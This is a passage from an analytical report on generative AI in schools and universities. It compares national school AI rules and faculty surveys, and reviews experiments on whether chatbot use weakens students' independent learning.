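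New Zealand's schools also differ widely in how they manage AI. The Education Review Office, the government's school reviewer, found in 2026 that AI use was already widespread, and that some schools had clear policies while others were still developing them. It also found strong demand for clearer direction and support, similar to the Indian principal's request for official guidelines. New Zealand's school system is much smaller and richer than India's, so lack of equipment can't be the only reason schools struggle to write rules.

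International schools, many of which charge high fees, have similar gaps. In December 2026, ISC Research, which studies the sector, published a survey of 241 school leaders in 64 countries. Only 7% of the schools (about 17) had a formal AI risk assessment and 2% (about 5) kept a register of how they used AI, according to Prospectus' *Only 7 per cent of international schools have a formal AI risk*. Half had officially adopted Google Gemini, so at least 43% of the schools had adopted it without a formal assessment.

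This sample shares some weaknesses with QS I-GAUGE's. Leaders rated their own schools, and ISC Research had hoped for more than 500 schools. Relocate Magazine's *International schools are adopting AI faster than they can govern it* (2026) reported that the rating scale came from Eblana Learning, a study partner with its own AI standards for schools. But leaders would be more likely to exaggerate their safeguards than to hide them, so the true share of schools with a risk assessment may be lower than 7%.

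The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards a national rule. In February 2026 its education ministry banned generative AI for pupils under 13 and prohibited its use in exams, according to Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026). Using it outside the approved framework breaches existing school regulations, Gulf News' *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools* reported. An age limit is easy for pupils to understand and for schools to apply consistently. But it doesn't specify how a 15-year-old may use AI for an essay, so teachers still have to decide. For pupils under 13, it bans supervised exercises with AI as well as essays copied from it.

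British ministers have been more hostile to chatbots. Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Paul Waugh, answering a Conservative's question about possible harm, said schools shouldn't use them. If India's ministry wanted to copy a foreign model, it would have to choose between very different ones.

### Do rules change what students do?

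There is little direct evidence, and what there is mostly comes from universities. Chahna Gonsalves, in *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations* (2024), studied a London business school that required students to submit a declaration about AI with their coursework. As many as 74% didn't comply. Students feared that an honest declaration would count against them, found the guidelines ambiguous and saw that staff enforced them inconsistently. The figure doesn't measure cheating, because some of those who left out the declaration may not have used AI. But it shows that a compulsory form can fail with adults who have a degree at stake, so a school can't expect a similar form to work by itself with 15-year-olds.

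The survey of international schools found that those with a named AI lead scored 2.85 out of 5 for readiness, compared with 2.24 for the others. The 13 schools with six or more governance documents averaged 3.37. These scores rate the schools' arrangements, not their pupils' behaviour, and having governance documents may itself raise a school's governance score. Well-organised schools are also likely to have both more documents and better-behaved pupils, so the two would be linked even if the documents had no effect on behaviour.

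A school system could test the effect of rules quite cheaply. CBSE could pick 100 willing schools and randomly assign half of them to use a task-by-task rule for one term, while the rest kept their usual instructions. At the end of the term, pupils in both groups would answer an anonymous questionnaire about their AI use and write an essay in class without AI. Comparing the two groups would show whether the rule changed how pupils say they use AI and whether it helped them learn more.

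## What do university faculty say about AI?

Most of the college and university faculty who answered QS I-GAUGE's survey expect AI to improve students' performance, and most also worry that it will weaken students' thinking. At least 54% must hold both views. Faculty in other countries are about as worried or more so, but those in North America are much less hopeful.

### What the faculty report found

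The results below come from the PTI story in Telangana Today. Like the schoolteachers, the faculty who answered chose to take part.

| What faculty said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make administrative work more efficient | 83% |
| Their institution is ready | about 80% |
| Relying too heavily on AI will reduce students' independent thinking and problem-solving | 78% |
| AI will boost students' academic performance | 76% |
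| Student-related concern: academic dishonesty | 72% |
| Resource requested: hands-on training workshops | 71% |
| Student-related concern: excessive dependence on AI to complete work | 63% |
| Resource requested: premium, enterprise-level AI tools | 61% |

PTI's opening says that 78% of faculty "fear" the effect of overuse, but the passage it quotes from the report says only that they "are concerned". The quoted statement is also about relying "too heavily" on AI, which is harmful by definition, so faculty could easily agree with it and still believe that most students use AI sensibly.

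The hopeful statement is broader than PTI's summary of it. The report's wording is that AI will boost performance "and create a more productive learning experience", so a lecturer who expects students to work faster but get the same marks cannot answer accurately. The 83% for administration is also a weak endorsement, because it concerns what AI could do, and a lecturer might agree after seeing a chatbot draft one letter.

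Enterprise-level tools are paid versions that an institution buys for its staff, usually under a contract that covers data. The shares of faculty who asked for these tools and for workshops add up to 132%, so at least 32% must have asked for both. Workshops may have ranked first because faculty can already use free chatbots but need time and help to learn to teach with them.

### Hope and worry in the same people

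In the survey, 76% of faculty expect AI to boost performance and 78% worry about independent thinking, so at least 54% hold both views. Only 24% don't expect a boost, so even if all of them worry, the remaining 54% who worry must also expect a boost.

At least 54% of faculty are both hopeful and worried about AI, assuming everyone answered both questions, though rounding could lower this minimum to 53%. The share could be as high as 76% if every hopeful person also worries, and would be about 59% if the two views were unrelated. At most 22% of faculty are hopeful without being worried, so those with both views outnumber those who are only hopeful by more than two to one.

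The two views are compatible because students' work can improve while their understanding gets worse. Coursera's *AI in Higher Education* (2026) quotes Abel Thayil, a postdoctoral researcher in Germany, who said ChatGPT had a few times helped him finish in a day what would otherwise have taken a week or two, but that working that fast sometimes meant not fully understanding the program. A student in the same position could hand in better code, get a better mark and be less able to write the next program alone.

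Faculty may also have different amounts of AI use in mind. They could expect students to benefit from asking a chatbot to explain a proof but be harmed by always asking it to write one. The two views conflict only if "performance" means what students can do without AI, such as in an exam, where weaker thinking should lower their marks. PTI's story doesn't show which kind of performance faculty meant.

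### Why 78% and 63% can both be right

78% of faculty worry about independent thinking, and 63% selected excessive dependence as a concern. Although the two concerns seem similar, at least 15% of faculty expressed the first without selecting the second.

The report's wording suggests that the two questions had different formats. The 78% apparently agreed with a statement, whereas dishonesty and dependence were the issues "most frequently selected" from a list. Respondents can agree with every statement in a questionnaire, but when choosing from a list they have to weigh concerns against each other, and the survey may limit how many they can choose. A lecturer who is mildly worried about dependence would probably agree with a statement about it, but might leave it off a list after ticking dishonesty and privacy.

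Another survey of faculty shows how large such a difference can be. In the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), 73% agreed that students use AI at the expense of developing their own skills. But when faculty had to choose which of four statements best described their feelings about AI and the future of teaching, only 35% chose the one that called AI a serious risk to human intellectual development. Part of the gap is due to that statement's stronger wording, and part to the format, since people who were both excited and worried had to pick one statement.

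The two items in the faculty report also differ in content, since dependence is a student behavior and weaker thinking is a possible effect of AI use. A lecturer whose students rarely use AI could worry that heavy use would weaken their thinking and still not consider them dependent.

The figures for dishonesty (72%) and dependence (63%) are easier to compare because they apparently come from the same list. Dishonesty may have come first because lecturers must decide right away how to mark a suspicious essay, while a student's weak reasoning may not cause trouble until a later course or a first job. A student who openly uses AI for every permitted task may be dependent on it without being dishonest.

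Faculty don't agree on what counts as dishonest. In *The AI Challenge*, Watson and Rainie asked American faculty about a student who writes a paper by following a detailed outline from AI. Fifty-two percent called this cheating, 29% called it legitimate and 18% weren't sure. In Coursera's survey, 41% of Indian educators and students regarded AI-assisted work as cheating, compared with 54% across five countries. Indian faculty may therefore consider fewer uses of AI dishonest than faculty elsewhere do, yet dishonesty was their most common concern about students.

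### Who answered the other surveys

The Digital Education Council, a membership organisation for universities, surveyed 18,114 faculty and 27,284 students in 35 countries. It publishes results by region, so the closest comparison for Indian faculty is Asia-Pacific. Its global averages are less useful because the regions didn't contribute equally. Worldwide, 88% of students use AI for learning, a higher share than in any region except Latin America (92%), so Latin Americans must make up a large part of the student sample unless the council weighted its results.

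Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities published Watson and Rainie's survey in January 2026. The 1,057 American faculty who responded in October and November 2025 were already known to the association. Watson and Rainie call the sample non-scientific and warn against generalising from it.

QS, the London company linked to QS I-GAUGE, ran its own global survey. *Generative AI In Higher Education*, by Spies, Brand and Berka, reports the answers of 634 academics in 86 countries, whom QS invited from among the respondents to its academic reputation survey. The average is about seven academics per country, too few for a separate figure on India.

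Coursera surveyed more than 4,200 students and university educators in India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States in October 2025. Of these surveys, Coursera's compares India with other countries most directly, but most of its Indian figures on attitudes combine educators with students. Coursera sells courses and AI tools to universities. The website MBAUniverse.com ran a smaller survey of 235 faculty at leading Indian business schools, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Grows In Indian B-Schools* (2025).

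| Survey | Closest question about benefits | Closest question about thinking or skills |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty report (India) | 76% expect better academic performance | 78% worry that heavy reliance reduces independent thinking |
| Digital Education Council (35 countries) | 63% of faculty who use AI say it improves their teaching | 73% say students use AI at the expense of their own skills |
| Watson and Rainie (US) | 27% expect better learning outcomes, 62% worse | 90% expect AI to diminish critical thinking |
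| Coursera (educators and students) | 76% in India expect better student attainment, 69% overall | – |
| Spies and colleagues (86 countries) | 74% see AI's role in society as positive | – |
| Free Press Journal (Indian business schools) | 51% report a favourable impact on student learning | – |

The survey by Spies and colleagues is the weakest match, although it comes from the same group as the faculty report. A professor could think that AI is good for medicine and industry but bad for first-year essays. The academics surveyed named ethical concerns as the greatest obstacle to using AI at their institutions, and 28% named limited skills and expertise.

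### Worry is more widespread than hope

Faculty in all three surveys that asked about AI's effect on students' thinking were worried about it, and American faculty were the most worried. Watson and Rainie's American survey found this concern among 90% of faculty, compared with 78% in the Indian survey, even though the American question didn't limit the harm to heavy use. Ninety-five percent of the American respondents also expected students to become over-reliant on AI, and 75% expected a lot of over-reliance.

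Two other American surveys had similar results. College Board's *Faculty Express Near-Universal Concern That Student AI Use Undermines Original Writing* (2026), based on responses from more than 3,000 faculty, reports the same concern about critical thinking. *Ahead of Midterms, Faculty Report Self-Censoring on DEI, Politics* (Whitford, 2026) reports that AI has made professors less confident that students' work is authentic. For that survey, Inside Higher Ed and Hanover Research emailed 100,296 faculty in September and October 2026 and heard back from 1,665, or fewer than 2%. Who chooses to respond can therefore distort American results as well as Indian ones.

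American faculty can also be both hopeful and worried. In Watson and Rainie's survey, 61% thought AI would enhance and customise learning, so at least 51% expected both this and weaker critical thinking. But many of them evidently expect more harm than benefit, since 62% foresee worse learning outcomes within five years.

The Digital Education Council found a similar contrast between regions. In Asia-Pacific, 57% of faculty chose a statement that they were excited about AI making learning more effective and accessible, and 29% chose one about AI posing a serious risk to intellectual development. In the United States and Canada, the shares were nearly reversed, at 26% and 55%.

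More than 29% of Asia-Pacific faculty may be worried, because each person could choose only one statement. Faculty could agree with the separate statement about students losing skills whatever else they felt. The United States and Canada had the highest regional share who agreed, at 80%, only seven points above the global average. Regions may therefore differ less in how many faculty worry than in whether worry or hope is the stronger feeling.

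The council's figures on teaching quality probably understate how much faculty optimism about AI differs by region. Sixty-six percent of respondents in Asia-Pacific and 37% in the United States and Canada agreed that AI helps them teach better. Only faculty who use AI in their teaching could answer, and they make up 82% of faculty in Asia-Pacific and 54% in the United States and Canada. If those who answered were typical users, about 54% of all faculty in Asia-Pacific and 20% in the United States and Canada use AI and find that it improves their teaching.

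### Are Indian faculty more hopeful?

Indian faculty are probably more hopeful about AI than American faculty, but by much less than the widest gap between survey results, 49 points, suggests. In India, 76% of surveyed faculty expect better academic performance, while 27% in the United States expect better learning outcomes. Part of the gap comes from the difference between the questions, since a lecturer who thinks chatbots raise marks without improving learning could say yes to the first and no to the second. The samples also differ in ways that nobody has measured.

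Coursera's survey used the same wording in each country. In India, 87% of respondents consider AI's impact on higher education positive, compared with 78% in the United States, 77% in the United Kingdom and 73% in Mexico. The share is higher in Saudi Arabia, at 91%.

India's lead could be partly due to a higher share of students in its sample. In Coursera's *95% of students and educators are using AI on campus* (2026), 83% of all students were positive, compared with 77% of educators. But India's 87% is higher than the average for students alone, so a higher share of students is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

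Coursera's nine-point gap may understate the real difference, because its American educators were unusually keen on AI. Seventy-five percent said they used it often or always in their work. Among Watson and Rainie's respondents, only 51% used generative AI at least several times a week, and 26% never used it. If Coursera reached mainly AI users in every country, it would have missed many of the sceptics who lower the American figures in other surveys.

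The business-school survey is a reason to treat the Indian 76% with caution. Only 51% of the faculty in that survey reported a favourable impact on student learning, although they work at some of the country's best-known institutions. Faculty may be more cautious about effects they have seen than about effects they expect. Only 7% of them were expert users, so limited experience with AI could also have lowered the 51% figure.

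The University of Kansas commentary *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much* suggests several reasons for the pessimism in North America. Americans have little trust in institutions or in the companies that make AI, many colleges have closed or merged, and losing a job can mean losing health insurance. People in countries with younger populations, including India, tend to be more optimistic. The commentary also cites a lack of direction from universities, and the Digital Education Council's results support this. In the United States and Canada, 24% of faculty said their institution gave little or no direction on AI, compared with 11% worldwide.

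Fear of losing their own jobs explains less, since faculty can evidently be excited about AI even if they think it might replace them. Asia-Pacific faculty were the most likely to see AI as a threat to their jobs, at 20%, and North American faculty were the least worried.

### How ready are the institutions?

PTI's story doesn't specify what faculty think their institutions are ready for. It could be buying software, teaching students about AI or dealing with AI-written essays. About 80% of faculty called their institution ready and about 71% asked for hands-on workshops, so at least half must have done both. For many of them, "ready" may mean that the institution is willing to adopt AI, rather than that its staff already know how to use it.

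Faculty elsewhere were more pessimistic when asked more specific questions. In the five countries Coursera surveyed, 28% of educators believed their university was ready to manage students' use of AI, and 25% thought they and their peers had the right skills. Among Watson and Rainie's respondents, 59% said their institution was not very or not at all prepared to use AI effectively in preparing students for the future.

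A survey of Indian institutions found more formal preparation, but it covered only 30 leading colleges and universities. EY-Parthenon, EY's strategy consultancy, conducted it with the business federation FICCI. EY's *Over Half of Indian HEIs adopt AI policies* (2025) reports that over 56% of the institutions had AI-related policies, 60% allowed students to use AI tools and 53% used generative AI to develop learning materials. EY also found that faculty readiness was uneven.

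The 57% figure for policies in EY's *AI for Higher Education* must be 17 of the 30 institutions (56.7%). Two other results, 39% with adaptive learning platforms and 38% with automated grading, don't match any whole number out of 30, so some institutions probably skipped those questions.

The headline about "Indian HEIs" (higher education institutions) is far too broad for this sample. In Coursera's survey, the United Kingdom had the highest share of educators who knew of a formal AI policy at their university, at 30%, so India's share was no higher. Leading institutions may be ahead of the rest, and some educators may not know that their university has a policy.

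Faculty may continue to want workshops, as they did in the faculty report, even where their universities already offer training. In the Digital Education Council's survey, 74% of Asia-Pacific faculty had taken AI training from their institution, compared with 64% worldwide and 47% in the United States and Canada. Yet only 29% of students worldwide thought their instructors were well equipped to guide them on AI. Students may judge harshly, but lecturers can also attend AI training without learning how to redesign an assignment. Worldwide, 62% of faculty wanted to learn how to integrate AI meaningfully into their teaching and curriculum, more than chose any other skill.

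## Does using AI weaken students' independent thinking?

It can, if students use AI to get answers. In several experiments, people who practised with a chatbot that would do the work for them scored lower once they lost access to it. Students who used AI for hints or explanations mostly did about as well as others, or better. These experiments tested particular skills, mostly in mathematics and writing, over periods from a few minutes to two years. None tested whether years of AI use weaken thinking in general, which is closer to what worries 78% of the faculty in QS I-GAUGE's survey.

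### How getting the answer can prevent learning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. To solve this one, a pupil has to remember that subtracting fractions requires a common denominator, turn 1/2 into 4/8, subtract to get 3/8, multiply to get 15/48 and simplify that to 5/16. Each step makes her recall something she once learned, and a wrong answer can show her which step she hasn't understood. If she types "answer?" into a chatbot, she gets the correct answer for her homework without practising any of these steps.

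Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for shifting mental work to a tool, such as a notebook or a calculator. Offloading does little harm when the work isn't what the person is trying to learn. A physics student who does long division on a calculator loses almost nothing, but a pupil who does the same in a lesson on long division is over-relying on the calculator.

AI can also increase learning, because a student can ask it to explain a difficult passage and then ask again. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combines both effects in a mathematical model of a student who divides her effort between reading and writing an essay. With AI as a tutor, she learns more from each minute of reading, so she has reason to read more. But if AI writes the essay, she has less reason to write, and also less reason to read, because her own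 knowledge no longer improves the essay. Whether she learns more or less overall depends on which effect is larger.

According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students about their use of AI. They propose a cycle in which delegating work to AI makes students less able to do it alone, so they delegate more. This is plausible, but one survey can't establish it, because students who were weaker from the start would also delegate more.

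### Why the test has to be without AI

When students use AI for marked work, a higher mark may mean that they learned more or that the AI did more of the work. The only way to tell is to test students without AI and compare those who practised with it to those who practised without it.

Students' performance without AI matters even if they will have AI at work, because school subjects build on earlier material. Liu and colleagues point out that a pupil who hasn't mastered fractions can't go on to algebra. Indian pupils also still sit their board examinations without a chatbot. The argument that only performance with AI matters is reasonable for tasks that nobody needs to understand.

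Another common argument is that students need the skill in order to catch the chatbot's mistakes. This argument was stronger in 2023, when chatbots often failed at school mathematics. It still applies when a student asks the wrong question and gets a correct answer to it.

A test taken minutes after students lose the chatbot may partly measure their annoyance at losing it, so a test a week later is better evidence of what they learned.

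### Trials in Indian schools

At least three trials have put generative AI into Indian classrooms, but no test results from them were found. *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (Bhardwaj and Bhutoria, 2026) describes one that ran in government schools in Rajasthan between December 2025 and February 2026. Teachers of classes 7 and 9 used a custom version of ChatGPT on a smartboard to revise mathematics and science with students before the annual examinations. The chatbot produced explanations and questions at three levels of difficulty. Teachers in the comparison schools led equivalent revision without technology.

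The Rajasthan pupils never used the AI themselves, so the trial can't show whether pupils come to depend on it. Seven of the 22 schools assigned to use AI withdrew because their teachers had to help revise the electoral roll, which left 15 AI schools and 21 comparison schools. The number of pupils fell from 1,395 at the first test to 1,126 at the last. The researchers registered the trial only after collecting the data and call their hypotheses exploratory.

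The other two trials are at City Montessori School, a private network in Lucknow. They use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that asks guiding questions instead of supplying answers. In *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, Valdes Aspillaga (2025) planned for about 100 classrooms in grades 8 and 9. Half would use Guided Learning in around half of their mathematics lessons for eight or nine weeks. Besides mathematics, the trial measures how well pupils judge their own understanding and adjust how they study, which is closer to independent thinking than an ordinary test score.

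Google's *Powering India’s Next Generation with the Science of Learning* reports an early result that in nearly three out of four conversations, pupils tried to develop their understanding rather than just pressing for an answer. These pupils were using a tool that rarely gives answers, and they might behave differently with an ordinary chatbot at home.

In the second, larger Lucknow trial, Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman plan to compare 112 classrooms that use Guided Learning in physics and chemistry with 128 that don't, covering about 9,000 pupils in all.

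There are published results from India for older, adaptive educational software, which assesses each pupil's level and picks exercises to match. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports that after 18 months, government-school pupils who used such a program scored 0.22 standard deviations (SD) higher in mathematics and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi than other pupils. A gain of 0.2 SD would put an average pupil ahead of about 58% of the comparison group.

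A trial of another adaptive program covered 14,000 pupils in 120 schools in Andhra Pradesh. EducationWorld reported that pupils who used the software made about 2.3 times the learning gains of those who didn't. In both programs, pupils had to do the exercises themselves. The results show that software can help in Indian government schools, but they don't show what happens when the software can also do the exercises for them.

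### How practice scores rose while exam scores fell

The clearest evidence of harm to school pupils comes from a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment there in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes of grades 9 to 11. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

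The researchers randomly assigned the classes to practise in one of three ways. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others had a plain chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and similar to ChatGPT. The rest had a version instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had supplied this version with the correct answers and common mistakes.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports scores from 0 to 1, shown in the table as points out of 100. Each of the two chatbot rows shows the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

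| How pupils practised | Practice score | Exam score without AI | Practice compared with textbook group | Exam compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | – | – |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 | +48% | −17% |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 | +127% | −1% |

During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 13.7 points (48%) above the textbook group's 28.4. On the exam, they scored 5.4 points (17%) below the textbook group's 32.1. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the chatbot pupils were well ahead, although they had learned less than the textbook group.

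The 17% drop is the same result as a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.19 standard deviations, though it sounds larger. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a loss of about 10, so the experiment gives good evidence of harm but doesn't measure its size precisely.

The harm seems to come from copying answers, not from the chatbot's mistakes. Pupils with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer, which GPT-4 got right only 51% of the time. But Bastani and colleagues found no sign that pupils did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 had got wrong through errors of reasoning, which were most of its mistakes. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would raise the practice scores further but wouldn't give pupils who copy any more practice at solving problems.

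Laptops are an unlikely explanation. Only the chatbot groups had laptops, which could have distracted them, but the pupils with the hint-giving chatbot did as well on the exam as the textbook group.

Pupils who used the hint-giving chatbot did about as well on the exam as the textbook group, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. They believed they had done better. Pupils with the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Students' opinions are therefore poor evidence of whether AI helps them learn, and so may be the opinions of teachers who see only the finished homework.

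The study covers one subject at one school, when chatbots were new, and students took each exam right after practising. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, said they had tested a single tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" and that much more work is needed on long-term learning (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

### Do people also give up sooner?

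Independent thinking depends partly on persistence, since a student who gives up after ten seconds won't find out whether she could have solved the problem. Liu and colleagues tested whether using a chatbot affects persistence in three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. The chatbot used GPT-5 and had the correct solutions in advance, so its mistakes can't explain the results.

In the first experiment, one group solved 12 fraction problems with the chatbot and the other solved them alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the other group. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

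The study's design may explain part of that gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People with weak skills could pass this filter with the chatbot's help, so the AI group probably kept more of them. In the second experiment, the researchers instead filtered everyone using a short test given before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance.

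The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. When both groups later worked without AI, the group that had used it answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the other group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. Performance without AI fell in all three experiments, and persistence clearly fell in two. The effects were smallest in the second experiment, which had the most participants and the best test of prior skill.

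How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same share as people who never had a chatbot.

But people chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison isn't an experiment. The people in the AI group who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without a chatbot. The chatbot can't have caused that difference. Those people may have been more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of people who ask for hints.

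Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't discover what they can do. A simpler explanation is that losing a tool that made the work easy irritated participants, who were paid the same however many problems they solved. In the second and third experiments, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it held only old solutions or general advice, which few people would miss. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

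### What "Your Brain on ChatGPT" measured

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is weak evidence about learning, though it is often cited as proof that ChatGPT harms the brain. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, eighteen used a search engine and eighteen had no help. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

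The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which the former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed some of the same effects. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt" because, as with borrowing, the writer saves effort now but is worse off later.

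Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in their comment on the study that it needed about 159 participants. That figure is based on a medium-sized effect and a 95% chance of detecting it, which is a strict standard. A smaller sample might be enough to detect a large effect. But the claim about lasting effects depends on the fourth session, which had 18 people in two groups. Some of the comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

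The brain measurements are also easy to misread. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another. Stanković and colleagues point out that a group with fewer of these connections doesn't necessarily have less brain activity overall. Lower connectivity could also reflect lower motivation or a different way of working.

The quotation result is easier to interpret. People who let ChatGPT write their sentences couldn't quote them afterward, presumably because they had never composed them. The search-engine group could quote its essays as well as the group that had no help, so using an outside tool didn't by itself cause the problem. This fits the idea that people learn little from work they don't do themselves, but the study doesn't show that anyone became worse at thinking.

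### When students learn more with AI

Contractor and Reyes found that access to an ordinary chatbot can increase learning. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had studied without ChatGPT averaged 56.3%, and access to it raised the average by 7.2 points (0.28 SD). A week later the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), which was not quite statistically significant.

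Some of the first gain may come from cheating. Students with ChatGPT were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. The effect a week later was smaller, but nobody broke the rules that time, so cheating did not inflate it.

Judging by the chat records, 61% of the students who used ChatGPT used it only as a tutor, mainly to get explanations, while 9% only had it do the work for them and 27% did both. Those who only had it do the work scored 1.5 standard deviations (SD) higher on their first essays than students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote alone, they scored slightly lower than the others (by 0.14 SD). This is the same reversal as in Turkey, but it comes from only about seven students, who had chosen to work that way.

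The fixed study time probably helps explain why the average student gained. Both groups worked for about the same time, and the students with ChatGPT spent more of it reading and searching. At home, students who finish an essay quickly with ChatGPT can stop working instead of using the time they saved to study.

Teacher-led trials in poorer countries have also had good results. In June and July 2024, the World Bank tested six weeks of after-school English classes in Nigeria with Microsoft Copilot, which then used GPT-4. The trial involved 800 first-year senior secondary students, and teachers led them through their conversations with Copilot, according to Vota (2025). *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a gain of 0.31 standard deviations. The students took the final test with pen and paper, according to the World Bank account quoted in Marginal Revolution's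 *More on the AI virtual tutor* (2025).

The Nigerian figure overstates what is known about AI and English. According to a conference summary of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, the test also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills. Students who had used a chatbot for six weeks had an obvious advantage in those parts. They did better in English too, but they had also attended extra classes with a teacher, and the published comparison is with students outside the programme. The trial shows that the programme as a whole worked, but not how much of the gain came from Copilot.

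GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the Turkish and Nigerian results are partly out of date. An eight-week trial of a newer model in Sierra Leone involved 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that pupils who used Gemini's Guided Learning gained 0.258 SD in mathematics. Teachers designed the lessons and led the discussions, and Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages.

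Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that pupils normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a year, so the comparison reflects slow progress in ordinary lessons as much as the effect of Gemini. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The schools were government-supported, according to the technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), and in that respect they are more like most Indian schools than the private schools in Lucknow are.

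Longer use at a larger scale has had smaller effects. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The researchers set Khanmigo to coach pupils rather than give answers. Pupils gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This gain comes from the site and the tutor together, so the AI's own contribution may be smaller.

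Closely supervised AI tutoring can be as effective as human tutoring, at least over a short period. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, in which expert tutors checked every message from Google's LearnLM before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with tiny changes or none, and the pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) reports that a carefully designed AI tutor improved performance in a Harvard physics course, but that few such systems have been thoroughly evaluated.

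Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29. This is good evidence against the claim that AI always harms learning. It doesn't predict how much a pupil will learn alone with a chatbot, because many of the experiments used tools that researchers had restricted or designed for teaching.

### What surveys and usage records add

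Surveys can show that heavy AI users think less critically, but not that AI is the reason. *PAUSE* (2026) cites a study of 666 people by Gerlich, which found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. AI may have weakened their thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may also use AI more, and a third factor, such as lack of time, could affect both. Only randomly assigning people to use AI or not makes the two groups alike in these respects from the start.

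Records of what students do are better evidence than questionnaires, though weaker than an experiment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform from before and after the release of ChatGPT. It compares supervised work with unsupervised work, and problems that students can easily give to a chatbot with problems they can't. If students had simply become lazier after the pandemic, their study time should have fallen on both kinds of problem.

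*PAUSE* reports that students spent much less time on the problems most exposed to AI after ChatGPT appeared, and later did worse on supervised questions about the same material. This suggests that students outside the laboratory often stop working when AI saves them time. But the platform couldn't detect who used a chatbot, and other changes could have affected these problems differently from less exposed ones. FutureEd, an American education think tank, notes that the study doesn't settle how much students use AI or how much harm it does.

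### What decides the outcome

The table converts the main results to standard deviations. A minus sign means that the group with AI did worse on the final test.

| Trial | How students used AI | Effect on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Alone, with answers on request | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving chatbot | Alone, with hints only | −0.01 SD |
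| Liu and colleagues, three experiments | Alone, with answers on request | −0.45, −0.20 and −0.42 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | As they liked, for a fixed time | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD a week later |
| De Simone and colleagues | In extra classes led by teachers | +0.31 SD |
| Ghahramani | In lessons led by teachers, with guiding questions | +0.26 SD |
| *One Click Away* | In daily remedial sessions, with coaching | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |

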